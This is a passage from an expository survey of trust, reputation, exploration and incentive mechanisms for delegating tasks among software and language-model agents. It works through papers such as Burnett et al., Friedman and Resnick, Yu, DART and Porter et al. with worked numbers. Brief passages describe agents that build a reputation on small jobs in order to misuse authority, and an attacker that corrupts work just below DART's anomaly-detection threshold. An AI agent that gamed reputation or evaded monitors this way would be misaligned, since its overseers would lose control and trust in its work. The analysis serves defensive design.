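| Advertised cost | 8 → 3 | 10 → 1 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Advertised quality | 9 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Trust: success | 0.93 → 10 | 0.42 → 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
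| Trust: cost | 0.63 → 7 | 0.95 → 10 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Trust: timeliness | 0.81 → 9 | 0.77 → 8 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Trust: quality | 0.42 → 5 | 0.71 → 8 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| **Result, first weights** | **6.741** | 5.411 | | |
| **Result, second weights** | 5.965 | **6.116** | | |

The first set of weights is nearly equal, with slightly more on success, and the truster chooses α. The second emphasises cost and quality, and the truster chooses β because it is more likely to keep to its price and promised quality. The truster can adjust its priorities from one task to the next without changing the trust scores. It might give more weight to success for a crucial task, and to cost for one that it has time to reassign.

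The second result is hard to defend if the scores are even roughly probabilities. α's success score is 0.93 and β's is 0.42, but with a weight of 0.05, moving from the fifth stratum to the tenth raises the result by only 3.5%. Under the expected-value rule, doubling the chance of success doubles the expected gain. Quality and punctuality matter little if the translation never arrives, so success shouldn't trade off against them on equal terms. However, Griffiths's scores are only comparative, so a truster can't use them in the expected-value rule either.

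A less obvious problem is that the cost factor depends on the unit of cost. If the two agents quoted their costs in units a hundred times smaller, as 800 and 1,000, the factors would change from 3 and 1 to 201 and 1. With the second set of weights, α's result would rise to 11.2 and β's would stay at 6.116, so α would win even though neither agent had changed its price. Dividing the lowest cost by each agent's cost would remove this dependence.

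Grouping scores into strata stops the truster from treating a tiny difference between two scores as meaningful. The truster breaks ties arbitrarily, which also spreads the work among more agents, but it can no longer distinguish agents in the same stratum. With ten strata, scores of 0.81 and 0.90 count as equal. Using more strata restores precision but also the risk of reading too much into small differences.

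Strata also exaggerate small differences at their edges. With ten strata, Griffiths's nearly equal scores of 0.5 and 0.50001 fall in the fifth and sixth strata. The truster would treat them as further apart than 0.50001 and 0.6, which share a stratum. A better test would compare the difference between two scores with their uncertainty. *Enhancing peer-to-peer collaboration using trust* (Griffiths, 2006) provides part of the information needed for this test by adding a confidence number to each of the four scores. This number rises with each update and decays over time. It can differ between one agent's scores, since a failed task provides no evidence about quality.

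### Choosing safeguards along with the agent

So far A has only been able to hire an agent on fixed terms or not hire it. If every candidate scores below the threshold, A hires nobody, so it learns nothing and the scores never improve. When agents come and go quickly, this can stop hiring across a whole system. *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Burnett, Norman and Sycara, 2011) lets the truster choose safeguards, called controls, along with the agent. The controls are monitoring, payments that depend on the result, and the job's effect on the trustee's reputation.

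In their model, the trustee decides how much effort to make. High effort costs it more and usually improves the chance of success. The truster therefore needs conditional trust scores, one for the trustee's chance of success with high effort and one for low effort. It then has five options:

- pay a flat fee and rely on the trustee's overall score;
- pay according to the outcome, without observing the effort;
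- pay for monitoring, and pay the trustee according to the effort it observes;
- pay according to the outcome, but count the change in the trustee's reputation as part of the reward;
- not delegate.

For each candidate, the truster works out the best contract under each option. It offers the job to the candidate whose contract has the highest expected utility, unless it would do better by not delegating. If that candidate refuses, the truster tries another.

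The payoffs from Burnett and colleagues' simulation show why the terms matter. A success is worth 12 to the truster and a failure −1. High effort reduces the trustee's payoff by 2 and low effort reduces it by 1, and the trustee accepts only if it expects a net gain of at least 1. Suppose a trustee succeeds 75% of the time with high effort and 25% with low effort.

A flat fee of 3 would cover high effort, but the trustee keeps the fee whatever it does, so it saves 1 by choosing low effort. If the truster instead pays 4 for a success and nothing for a failure, the trustee earns on average $0.75\times4-2=1$ from high effort and $0.25\times4-1=0$ from low effort. The trustee now prefers high effort, and the average payment is still 3.

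| Terms | Effort the trustee chooses | Truster's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of 3 | Low | −0.75 |
| 4 for a success, 0 for a failure | High | 5.75 |
| 3 for high effort, 0 for low, with monitoring at a cost of 2 | High | 3.75 |
| No delegation | | 0 |

The right contract makes an unprofitable job profitable without any change in the trustee. To write the outcome-based contract, the truster needs to know the figures of 75% and 25%, and it can't learn them unless it sees how much effort went into each job. Once it knows them, it can skip monitoring, which costs 2, because the contract produces the same effort.

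To decide whether monitoring is worth its cost, the truster calculates what its expected gain on the next job would be after observing one more success, and after observing one more failure. The value of monitoring is the larger of these two gains minus the current expected gain. Suppose the truster has no record of a trustee's work at high effort, so the trustee's score starts at 0.5. With an average payment of 3, the truster expects to gain 2.5. A success would raise the score to 0.67 and the expected gain to 4.67. The difference, 2.17, is more than the monitoring cost of 2, so the truster monitors. If the job succeeds, a second success would add only 1.08, which is less than the cost, so the truster stops monitoring.

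This calculation treats the good result as certain. If the job failed instead, the truster would still expect to gain 0.33 from hiring the trustee again. With no other agent available, it would hire the trustee after either result, so the observation can't affect its next decision. The formula also understates the value of observing because it looks only one job ahead, although the truster may use what it learns many times. The method is best seen as a rule of thumb for stopping monitoring once a record is reasonably long.

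Reputation gives a trustee an incentive to do well because a better record lets it charge more. In the model, trustees compete on expected loss, which is their chance of failure times the minimum profit they ask for. Suppose a trustee with five successes and one failure has a score of 0.75 and can ask for 1. To stay level with its competitors, it could ask for 1.125 after another success but only 0.75 after a failure. The incentive to succeed at the next job is therefore worth 0.375, and it costs the truster nothing. The incentive disappears if the trustee has no competitors, or if other agents never hear about the result.

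### What the controls achieved

Burnett and colleagues tested the model with 500 trustees and 40 trusters over 500 steps. Agents could interact only within temporary groups of ten, which lasted five steps each. In each step, each truster had an 80% chance of looking for a partner, and each agent had a 1% chance of leaving and being replaced by a new agent of the same type. The researchers drew the quality of each job from a bell curve and counted anything above 0.5 as a success, which implies the following success rates for the five types of trustee.

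| Type of trustee | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 2% | 25% |
| 4 | 31% | 2% |
| 5 | 31% | 31% |

The fourth type does worse when it tries harder, because its low-effort work is erratic and sometimes good by chance. A truster must therefore learn which trustees are good overall and which are worth paying for extra effort.

| Options open to the trusters | Average gain per interaction |
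|---|---|
| Flat fee only | 1.8 |
| Outcome-based contracts, no monitoring | about 0 |
| The same contracts, with monitoring allowed | rising to about 2.4 |
| Monitoring and reputational incentives | about 3.6 |

Trusters that couldn't monitor did worse with outcome-based contracts than with a flat fee. They never learned how effort affected each trustee's work, so they had no sound basis for setting the payments. Trusters that paid flat fees could still learn which agents had good overall records, and a trustee of the first type is profitable even at low effort. Trusters that could monitor did so heavily at first and less as their records grew, but they never stopped, because new agents kept arriving.

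The last row shows the largest gain, but some of it may come from lower payments rather than better work, since the truster deducts the value of reputation from what it pays. The simulation assumes that monitoring reveals effort without error and that trustees respond rationally to incentives. The truster also has to know the trustee's cost of effort, which a trustee could profit by exaggerating. With agents built on language models, the payment would have to influence the owner, who can choose a cheaper model or give the agent less computing time.

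### Authority that grows with reputation

A truster can also limit the harm an agent can do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes that an agent's authority depend on its reputation. Agents with little trust would work under strict limits, such as a cap on the value of each transaction and compulsory oversight, while agents with a strong reputation would work with little intervention. The paper defines reputation as an agent's public record and trust as a private threshold that each truster sets for the task, so a reputable agent may still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes task.

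The framework treats permissions in the same way. For routine tasks whose effects A can undo, an agent might get standing access once its reputation passes a threshold. In areas such as healthcare, it would get access only for the duration of the task, and sometimes only after a person approved it. A sudden drop in reputation would cancel its permissions at once. An agent that passed on part of a task would pass on only the permissions needed for that part. Tomašev and colleagues would skip the negotiation and checking for short, simple and predictable tasks, because they accept that these steps could take more effort than the task is worth. They report no experiment on this proposal, so there is no evidence yet on how well graduated authority would work or where to set the levels.

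The expected-value rule suggests one way to set them. A should give an agent only tasks on which the possible damage is below

$$D_{\max}=\frac{pG-c}{1-p}$$

With a task value of 100 and a price of 40, the limit is 260 for B's score of 0.83, 500 for a score of 0.90, 2,900 for 0.98 and 5,900 for 0.99. The limit rises steeply near the top of the scale, where scores are hardest to estimate precisely and a difference of one percentage point roughly doubles it. The formula also works only if an agent is as reliable with high stakes as with low ones. A dishonest agent could complete 98 small jobs to bring its beta score to 0.99, then use its new authority to do up to 5,900 of damage. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents can inflate their reputations by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks, and suggest replacing the single score with credentials for particular kinds of work. A could also keep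 a separate record for each level of risk.

Another precaution is to grant authority slowly and withdraw it quickly. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) studies a policy that combines trust, operational stability and the risk of the situation into one score. An agent moves up a level only after its score exceeds the boundary by a set margin for several consecutive readings, but a sharp drop restricts it immediately. In a simpler version of this rule, an agent has the higher level only while its last ten jobs have all succeeded. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time would then have the higher level for 90% of its jobs. The share falls to 35% at a success rate of 90%, and to 3% at 70%. The rule separates excellent agents from good ones, but a good agent keeps losing its authority through chance failures. Such a strict rule is reasonable if the higher level allows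 irreversible actions, but wasteful if it only saves A a few checks.

*The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for running agents within a company, sets a level of autonomy for each of an agent's skills instead of for the agent as a whole. A sales agent could have full autonomy to assess potential customers but restricted autonomy to negotiate contracts. Software may lower a level after a serious decline in performance, but only a person may raise one, and actions such as large refunds always need approval. These rules prevent an agent from gaining authority automatically by building up a record on small jobs, provided that the person looks at more than the score. The design does not specify how ordinary outcomes should affect the levels.

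Trust also lets A check an agent's work less often, which *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) treats as the main function of trust. A check that catches every failure before it does damage is worth making if it costs less than $(1-p)D$. With damage of 200, A should be willing to spend up to 33 on checking a document from B, but only up to 2 on one from an agent with a score of 0.99.

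But A only records outcomes for the documents it checks. If B's success rate fell from 0.9 to 0.4, A would record a failure after fewer than two jobs on average if it checked every document, and after about 17 if it checked one in ten, chosen at random. If A had stopped checking, B's score would stay high however many documents B got wrong.

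## Trying new agents and spreading the work

A has no outcomes to check for an agent it never hires. Suppose A knows two more translators, F and G. F has succeeded at 6 of 10 jobs, so its beta score is 7/12, or 0.58. G failed the only job A gave it, so its score is 1/3, or 0.33. A doesn't know that F's real success rate is 0.6 and G's is 0.9.

If A always chooses the highest score, G gets another job only if F's score falls below 0.33. For that to happen, F would have to fail ten more jobs, plus two more for each job it completes successfully. The chance of this ever happening is about 1 in 2,500. Every hundred documents sent to F instead of G lead to about 30 extra failures.

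Under the rule, an overrated agent keeps getting work until its failures lower its score, but an underrated agent gets no work, so its score doesn't change. One unlucky job can therefore exclude an agent permanently. A truster can also end up sending nearly all its work to one partner this way, as in Griffiths's simulations. Decay helps a little. If old outcomes lose weight as time passes, G's score climbs back towards 0.5, and A may try G again after F has had a bad run.

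### Rules for exploring

Exploration means giving work to an agent partly to learn how good it is. Statisticians study this as the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Four of their rules are easy to apply to trust scores.

The simplest method is for A to pick a candidate at random in, say, 10% of cases and the highest-scoring candidate otherwise. With two candidates, G then gets one job in twenty. Two straight successes would raise G's score to 0.60 and put it ahead of F, but that would take about 40 documents on average. Even after A has learned that G is better, F still gets 5% of the work, causing 1.5 extra failures per hundred documents. A could lower the 10% over time.

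Softmax choice favours agents with better scores. A chooses each candidate $i$ with a probability that depends on its score $s_i$ and a constant $T$, the temperature:

$$P_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

G gets the next job 8% of the time with $T=0.1$ and 44% with $T=1$. At $T=1$, scores between 0 and 1 are too close together for the exponential to separate them much. Softmax also doesn't account for the amount of evidence, so G's chance would be the same if its score of 0.33 came from a thousand jobs.

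Upper confidence bounds take the evidence into account. A gives each agent a bonus for uncertainty and chooses the highest total. In the best-known version, UCB1, an agent with $m$ successes in $k$ jobs, out of $N$ jobs that A has assigned altogether, gets

$$\frac{m}{k}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{k}}$$

F's total is 0.60 + 0.69 = 1.29, and G's is 0 + 2.19 = 2.19, so G gets the document. G also gets the next one, whether or not it succeeds with the first. If it fails both, its total falls just below F's and A goes back to F. The bonus has the opposite effect to the Wilson lower bound, which lowers the score of an agent with a short record. A might reasonably use the lower bound for contracts and the upper bound for letters in which mistakes do no harm.

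In Thompson sampling, A draws a random number from each agent's beta distribution and chooses the agent with the highest draw. F's distribution has parameters 7 and 5, and G's has parameters 1 and 2. To draw from a distribution, A can pick a random fraction $u$ between 0 and 1 and find the value that has that fraction of the distribution below it. For G, this value is $1-\sqrt{1-u}$. If A picks $u = 0.32$ for F and $u = 0.80$ for G, F's draw is 0.52 and G's is 0.55, so G gets the document. If G succeeds, its parameters become 2 and 2 and its score rises to 0.50. If it fails, they become 1 and 3 and its score drops to 0.25.

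G wins such a draw 19% of the time. Given A's records and the uniform prior, this is also the probability that G is the better translator. The table compares the rules.

| Rule | G's chance of the next job | After G succeeds at it | After G fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random choice in 10% of cases | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Softmax, $T=0.1$ | 8% | 30% | 3% |
| Softmax, $T=1$ | 44% | 48% | 42% |
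| UCB1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | 19% | 38% | 10% |

When success rates are fixed, total regret under UCB1 and Thompson sampling grows only with the logarithm of the number of jobs, whereas making a constant share of choices at random causes regret to grow in proportion to the number of jobs. If the success rates change, A can combine Thompson sampling with decay. Decay shrinks the counts from past jobs, which keeps the distributions wide, so A continues to give neglected agents an occasional job.

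### What a trial costs

By A's estimates, giving a document to G instead of F loses 0.58 − 0.33 = 0.25 expected successes. If a good translation is worth 100 and both translators charge the same, the expected loss is 25. If a failure would also do damage of 200, the expected loss is 75. A should try G on documents where a failure would do no damage, when it can, although success with letters may not predict success with contracts. A could also give the same document to both translators, which adds a second fee but leaves A with F's version if G fails.

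The benefit depends on how much work A still has to assign. Suppose F's success rate is exactly 0.583. If A could learn G's rate for certain and then use whichever agent was better, it would gain on average

$$\int_{0.583}^{1}(p-0.583)\,2(1-p)\,dp=\frac{(1-0.583)^3}{3}=0.024$$

successes on each later document. Even if a single trial revealed G's ability perfectly, A would need at least eleven more documents to recover the cost. A real trial reveals much less, because one success lifts G only to 0.50, which is still below F. With five documents left, A should stay with F, even though G is in fact the better translator.

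### Agents without a record

A newcomer's score depends entirely on the prior. Under the uniform prior, the score starts at 0.50, so a truster that always picks the agent with the highest score will not try the newcomer while F, which scores higher, is available. Thompson sampling would choose the newcomer over F for the next job 42% of the time.

An optimistic prior makes A try newcomers even under the highest-score rule. If A credits each newcomer with three imaginary successes and one failure, newcomers start at 0.75. One real failure lowers that score to 0.60, still above F's, and a second lowers it to 0.50, below F's. Every newcomer therefore gets at least two jobs. If there were twenty newcomers that always failed, A would go through 40 failures before returning to F. A pessimistic prior, with one imaginary success and three failures, starts newcomers at 0.25. This avoids those failures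 but also shuts out good newcomers while F's score stays above 0.25.

A can do better than using the same prior for every newcomer if it can see some of the newcomer's features. Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2013), in *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems*, let trusters learn stereotypes, which link the visible features of past partners to how those partners behaved. The truster then applies the stereotypes to agents it has never dealt with. For a translator, the features might be its owner, its certification or the language model it runs on.

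Suppose translators that run on a certain model have succeeded at 85% of the jobs A gave them. A can use 0.85 as the base rate in subjective logic for the next such translator, equivalent to 1.7 imaginary successes and 0.3 imaginary failures. The newcomer's score starts at 0.85, and one failure brings it down to 0.57. After ten jobs the base rate contributes at most 0.14 to the score, so the agent's own record has largely replaced the stereotype.

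According to Burnett and colleagues, stereotypes give a truster more confidence in its estimates when it has little experience of a trustee and few reports about it. Agents can also share stereotypes, and a truster can use them to detect bias in other agents' opinions. These uses require features that correlate with performance and that agents can't easily fake. An unfavourable stereotype can also prevent a truster from correcting its mistakes about a whole group. If A starts every translator from a certain owner at 0.3 and always picks the highest score, none of them will get a job that might show A's estimate was wrong.

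### Agents that come back under a new name

Under the uniform prior, registering again under a new name would raise G's score from 0.33 to 0.50 and its chance of getting the next job under Thompson sampling from 19% to 42%. With the optimistic prior, even F would gain, since newcomers would start at 0.75 and F has only 0.58. When agents can freely take new names, none has to keep a score below the one newcomers get, so the more generously a truster treats newcomers, the less it can punish failure.

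Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much honest newcomers lose because of this. In their model, players meet in random pairs and each either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. If both defect, each gets 0. Everyone can see the history of every name. In each period, a fraction $\alpha$ of the players leaves for good and new players replace them.

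If players can't change names, full cooperation is stable. Each player cooperates with newcomers and with anyone who behaved properly in the last period, and defects against the rest. If changing names is free, this strategy fails because a player can defect, collect the 2 and return as a newcomer. The players could instead threaten that everyone will defect forever after a single defection, but in a large population somebody will soon defect by mistake or out of malice and end cooperation for everyone.

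A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers pay dues. A newcomer cooperates with established players, who defect against it with probability

$$\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)}$$

in a large population where mistakes are rare. This is just enough to make the expected loss from starting again equal to the gain from one defection. If a tenth of the players leave in each period, established players exploit newcomers in 58% of their meetings. The average payoff per period is $1-\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, or about 0.95 instead of 1.

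Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does significantly better in a large population with occasional mistakes. The loss therefore comes from letting agents take new names freely, and it grows with faster turnover. Newcomers who have done nothing wrong bear this loss because nobody can tell them apart from cheats who have returned under new names.

The dues can be a lower price, as when new sellers on eBay accept less for their goods. A discount could also pay for exploration. If G charged 25 less for its second job, A would lose nothing by trying it. Friedman and Resnick find that direct transfers from newcomers to established players waste less than starting newcomers on low-stakes dealings, from which both sides gain less. This finding counts against limiting new agents to small tasks, but all the players in the model are able to cooperate. A new translator may be incompetent,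 and small tasks limit the damage it can do.

An entry fee would also discourage players from changing names. But a fee that deters a rich cheat may keep out poor honest players, and players who expect to leave soon may not recover it. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that issues each person only one special name for each community. The intermediary can use a blind signature, a cryptographic method, to certify the name without learning which one it has certified. Players distrust anyone without such a name, so full cooperation becomes possible again, apart from mistakes. For software agents, the intermediary would have to tie the name to an owner, because one owner can create any number of agents.

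### When everyone picks the same agent

A good score can also harm the agent that has it. If many trusters choose B, its queue grows and its translations arrive late. A late translation may be useless to A, so A records a failure. B's score then falls even though its translations are as good as before.

Yu (2016), in *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques*, simulated this with 1,000 trusters and 200 trustees over 500 steps. Half the trustees did good work 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Each truster needed one job done per step. It chose the trustee with the highest beta score 85% of the time and a random one otherwise. A trustee could serve at most ten requests at a time, so the 100 good ones could handle 1,000 between them, but only if the work was spread evenly. The trusters counted any result that took more than three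 steps as a failure.

The good trustees' reputations averaged only 0.53 or 0.43, depending on whether they cleared overdue requests from their queues, against a true quality of 0.9. Their reputations rose and fell repeatedly. A trustee with few requests did its work well and on time, so its reputation rose. Many trusters then sent it requests, its work ran late and its reputation collapsed. In a later simulation, one good trustee needed about 15 steps to reach a reputation of 0.8. It then spent some 250 steps working through the resulting backlog, and its reputation fell to about 0.1 before trusters rediscovered it.

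The random choices in these simulations did not prevent the crowding, because each truster still gave the other 85% of its jobs to the best trustee it knew. A trustee's low score fairly predicts what A will get while the queue is long, but the score stays low after the queue has cleared. A could avoid this by scoring quality and punctuality separately and asking about the queue before assigning a job.

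Yu, Miao and colleagues, in *A Reputation Management Approach for Resource Constrained Trustee Agents* (2013), put the remedy in the trustee's hands and let it decide which requests to accept. In the version that Yu describes, called DRAFT, the trustee calculates for each kind of task

$$V\tau G-Q$$

Here $\tau$ is the trustee's reputation for that kind of task, $G$ is the gain from a success, $Q$ is the number of such tasks already waiting, and $V$ sets how much gain matters compared with delay. The trustee accepts tasks only while the result is positive and it has spare capacity. With $V=10$, $G=1$ and a reputation of 0.9, it stops accepting once nine tasks are waiting. It refuses the rest immediately so that the trusters can try other agents.

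Yu compared DRAFT with trustees that accepted every task, using 100 trustees of four quality levels, 1,000 trusters and ten runs of 1,000 steps. Only 24% of the tasks completed by the accept-everything trustees were on time, while every task accepted under DRAFT was on time and the best trustees shared the work almost equally. The comparison may overstate DRAFT's advantage, because trusters refused by every trustee had to ask again in a later step, and the figure for accepted tasks may not include that wait.

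A central broker can spread the work instead. Yu, Shen and colleagues, in *A Reputation-aware Decision-making Approach for Improving the Efficiency of Crowdsourcing Systems*, rank workers by

$$V(g\tau-c)-Q+\theta$$

where $g$ is the gain from a good result, $c$ the cost of delegating and $\theta$ the worker's target queue length. With $V=10$, $g=1$ and equal costs and targets, 0.1 of reputation is worth one place in the queue. A worker with a reputation of 0.7 and three tasks waiting ranks above one with 0.9 and eight waiting. The broker raised the total benefit in simulations, at a small cost in average quality because some tasks went to less reliable workers.

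Yu considers overload a problem mainly when people do the work, since software can usually handle far more requests. *Reputation-aware Task Allocation for Human Trustees* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2014) adapts the method to human workers, for whom each extra payment adds less to well-being than the one before. In a simulation based on how 122 students divided up 733 tasks over eight weeks, the adapted method did better than five alternatives, especially when there was a lot of work. Agents built on language models fall somewhere between people and other software. An owner can run more copies, but each copy costs money, and model providers limit how many requests they accept.

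### Skill, reputation and load in one formula

Kumal, Liu and Xu (2026), in *DART*, combine these considerations for teams of language-model agents. A central program scores each agent for a task by

$$\Phi=\lambda_1M+\lambda_2\,\rho M-\lambda_3L$$

$M$ measures how well the agent's skills match the task, $\rho$ is its reputation and $L$ is the share of its capacity already in use. All three run from 0 to 1, and the weights sum to 1. Because the formula multiplies reputation by skill match, a good reputation adds nothing on a task that needs none of the agent's skills.

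Suppose the weights are equal and two agents both have a skill match of 0.9. The first has a reputation of 0.8 but is 90% busy, so it scores 0.24. The second has a reputation of 0.5 but is only 20% busy, so it scores 0.38 and is more likely to be chosen.

DART's skill match ignores how skilled an agent is. It is a cosine similarity, which compares only the proportions of the agent's skills with those the task requires. An agent that is equally poor at everything therefore gets the same match as one that is equally excellent at everything. Only reputation can distinguish the two, but DART keeps one reputation per agent instead of one per skill.

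DART then chooses an agent by softmax with a temperature of 1. Since $\Phi$ can differ by at most 1 between any two agents, the best possible agent is at most $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely to get a task as the worst. Among 19 agents, an ideal one competing with 18 of the worst possible would get only 13% of the tasks. With the formula as printed, DART therefore explores a great deal and makes little use of what it learns, which a lower temperature would fix.

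Kumal and colleagues tested DART with 19 agents on 150 tasks, including database queries and simulated household chores. They ran each version five times.

| Version | Average success rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Skill match only | 89.07% | 2.14 |
| With reputation | 90.40% | 1.92 |
| With reputation and load | 90.93% | 3.08 |
| Full system | 93.33% | 2.26 |

Adding reputation gained two tasks in 150, and adding load gained less than one. Both differences are smaller than the usual variation between runs. The full system's lead over skill matching alone is probably real, at about three standard errors, but the full system also adds incentives and a detector for abnormal behaviour. The test was also a poor one for the load penalty because the program handled tasks one after another, which gave queues little chance to build up.

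In another test, Kumal and colleagues added three agents that started corrupting their work in round 30. The detector excluded an agent once its average anomaly score over its last five tasks reached 0.65. It took two rounds to exclude the agent that corrupted all its work, 11 to exclude one that corrupted 70%, and 20 to exclude one that corrupted 60%. It excluded no honest agents. Kumal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker that knew the threshold could stay below it by corrupting less of its work.

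An excluded agent could also register again and start with the neutral reputation of 0.50 that DART gives every newcomer, but it would have to deposit a new stake, which serves as an entry fee. The tests did not include such an agent, so they don't show how large the stake would have to be to deter one or how many honest newcomers it would keep out.

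## Allocating tasks when agents may misreport

B knows what a job will cost it and whether its owner has just changed its language model. A can only infer this from B's record, so A might do better to ask B directly. Whether A can trust the answer depends on B's interests.

### When one owner controls all the agents

Suppose one company owns A, B and C. None of them gains by misleading the others, so A can take their reports at face value when looking for the best assignment. For a single task, A chooses the agent with the highest expected value. When there are several tasks and the agents have limited capacity, A has to decide all the assignments together. For example, suppose A has to assign a letter and a contract of equal value, and the two translators cost the same and have time for only one document each.

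| Probability of success | Letter | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If A first gives the letter to the better candidate, B gets it and C gets the contract, for 1.3 expected successes. Swapping them gives 1.6. In general, A looks for the set of pairings between agents $i$ and tasks $j$ that maximises

$$\sum_{(i,j)}\left(p_{ij}V_j-c_{ij}\right)$$

where $V_j$ is the value of the task, $p_{ij}$ the agent's probability of success and $c_{ij}$ its cost. When each agent takes one task, standard algorithms find the best set quickly, even for thousands of agents. *IEMAS* (2026), a design for sending requests to language-model agents, solves its version as a flow problem, in which requests pass through a network to the agents at the lowest total cost.

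Allocation is harder when tasks are worth more together than apart, because the value of a reliable agent then depends on who does the other tasks, and the allocator cannot judge each agent separately. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2009) describes three tasks that are worth 100 if all of them succeed, 10 if only the first two do, and nothing if only the third does. Suppose every other combination is also worth nothing. If each agent succeeds 90% of the time, the expected value is 73.7. Replacing the agent on the third task with one that succeeds 60% of the time reduces it to 51.8, although the third task has no value by itself.

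### When the agents have interests of their own

If B and C belong to other owners, each may report whatever brings it the most profit. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) starts with agents that have no costs. The truster asks each agent for its probability of success, picks the agent with the highest and pays it a fixed sum if the task succeeds. Every agent then claims a probability of 1, since a higher claim can win it more work and carries no penalty, so the truster learns nothing from the answers.

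Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested agents do best by telling the truth. Porter and colleagues want a rule with four properties:

- an agent does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report;
- an honest agent never expects to lose by taking part;
- the truster never expects to lose either;
- the task goes to the agent that produces the highest expected surplus, which is the value of the result minus the cost of the work.

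Economists already had such a rule, the second-price auction, for agents that always succeed and differ only in cost. The agent with the lowest bid wins and receives the second-lowest bid. Its bid determines whether it wins but not how much it receives, so it has no reason to misstate its cost. *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies a similar rule to jobs that require many connected calls to language models. Providers report only their costs, and a provider never gets more work by reporting a higher cost.

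### How an ordinary auction rewards a false claim

The second-price auction does not work when agents' probabilities of success are private. In Ramchurn and colleagues' example, a film company values having some images rendered at 300, and three data centres offer to do the work.

| | Cost | Probability of success | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Agent 2 | 150 | 0.9 | 120 |
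| Agent 3 | 200 | 1 | 100 |

Agent 2 should get the task. The natural way to extend the auction is to pay the winner the expected value of its work minus the best surplus available without it. If all three agents are honest, agent 2 receives 270 − 100 = 170 and makes a profit of 20, and the company expects to gain 100.

Suppose agent 1 claims it is certain to succeed. Its surplus appears to be 200, so it wins and receives 300 − 120 = 180. After its cost of 100, it makes a profit of 80, while the company has paid 180 for work with an expected value of 150. The other agents have the same reason to exaggerate. If all three claim certainty, agent 1 wins because it is the cheapest, and the company expects only to break even.

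The claim is profitable because it raises both the agent's chance of winning and its payment if it wins. A false claim about cost does not do both in the original auction.

### Making the payment depend on the result

Porter and colleagues replace the claimed probability in the payment with the actual outcome. The truster still gives the task to the agent with the highest reported surplus, but it pays the winner

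$$V\mu-H$$

where $\mu$ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $H$ is the highest surplus that any other agent reported, or 0 if none was positive. A negative payment is a fine.

| | After a success | After a failure | Average payment | Cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, falsely claiming certainty | 180 | −120 | 30 | 100 | **−70** |
| Agent 2, reporting honestly | 200 | −100 | 170 | 150 | **20** |

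The winner's expected gain is its true surplus minus that of the best alternative, $(pV-c)-H$, where $p$ is its real probability and $c$ its real cost. An agent therefore gains by winning exactly when it is the best choice, and an honest report makes it win in exactly those cases. Understating its ability doesn't help either. If agent 2 claimed a probability of 0.8, its reported surplus would be 90, so agent 3 would win and agent 2 would lose its expected gain of 20.

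For a single task, this rule has all four properties, but it also puts all the risk on the winner. The company gains 100 either way, because after a success it pays 200 for work worth 300, and after a failure it collects a fine of 100. Agent 2 spends 150 on the work whether or not it succeeds, so it gains 50 from a success. A failure costs it 250, including the fine, and it needs five successes to recover that loss.

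The proof assumes that agents care only about their average profit. That might be true of the owner of a large data centre, but the owner of a small one could go bankrupt before its gains and losses averaged out. Porter and colleagues call the fine undesirable and say they do not know how to avoid it in general. A lump sum large enough to cover every possible loss would make the payments far too high. An owner that can abandon its name can escape the debt, so the truster would need to collect a deposit in advance.

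Payment by result also gives the truster a reason to lie. If the company called a successful job a failure, it would keep the images, save 200 and collect 100. Ramchurn and colleagues answer that the company wants its data centre to stay in business for the next job. That may restrain a regular customer, but not one that needs only a single job.

If the truster can check what the work cost, it can use much smaller penalties. In another of Porter and colleagues' mechanisms, the truster refunds the winner's actual cost and gives every agent a small share of the realised surplus. With a share of 5%, each of the three data centres gains 7.5 if agent 2 succeeds and loses 7.5 if it fails, an average gain of 6. If agent 1 won by lying, its average share would fall to 2.5. The company keeps 102 on average, slightly more than before. But honesty is now an agent's best policy only if the others are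 honest too, and a winner that gets its costs back has little reason to keep them down.

The four properties also hold for several tasks if the tasks' values add up, but they can't all hold when tasks are valuable only in combination. Suppose a job is worth 3 if both halves succeed and nothing otherwise. Two agents can each do a different half, with certainty and at no cost. If either agent were missing, the job would be worth nothing, so each receives 3, and the truster pays 6 for work worth 3. Porter and colleagues prove that no rule avoids this conflict in general. Their rule keeps agents honest and picks the best allocation, but the truster may lose money.

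### When agents also report on one another

A data centre that overrates itself can mislead a customer even when it reports honestly. In a later stage of Ramchurn and colleagues' example, one firm believes its images are good enough for a feature film, but the company that ordered them disagrees. Ramchurn and colleagues therefore let every agent report a probability of success for each agent, including itself. A trust function combines these reports into one probability for each agent, usually as a weighted average. The mechanism is meant to remove the reason for making false reports, whereas statistical filters such as the one in TRAVOS try to detect them.

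Porter's payments no longer achieve that. Suppose agents J and K compete for a task that is worth 1 and costs them nothing, and the truster gives their reports equal weight.

| | Probability for J | Probability for K |
|---|---|---|
| J's report | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| K's report | 0.8 | 0.6 |
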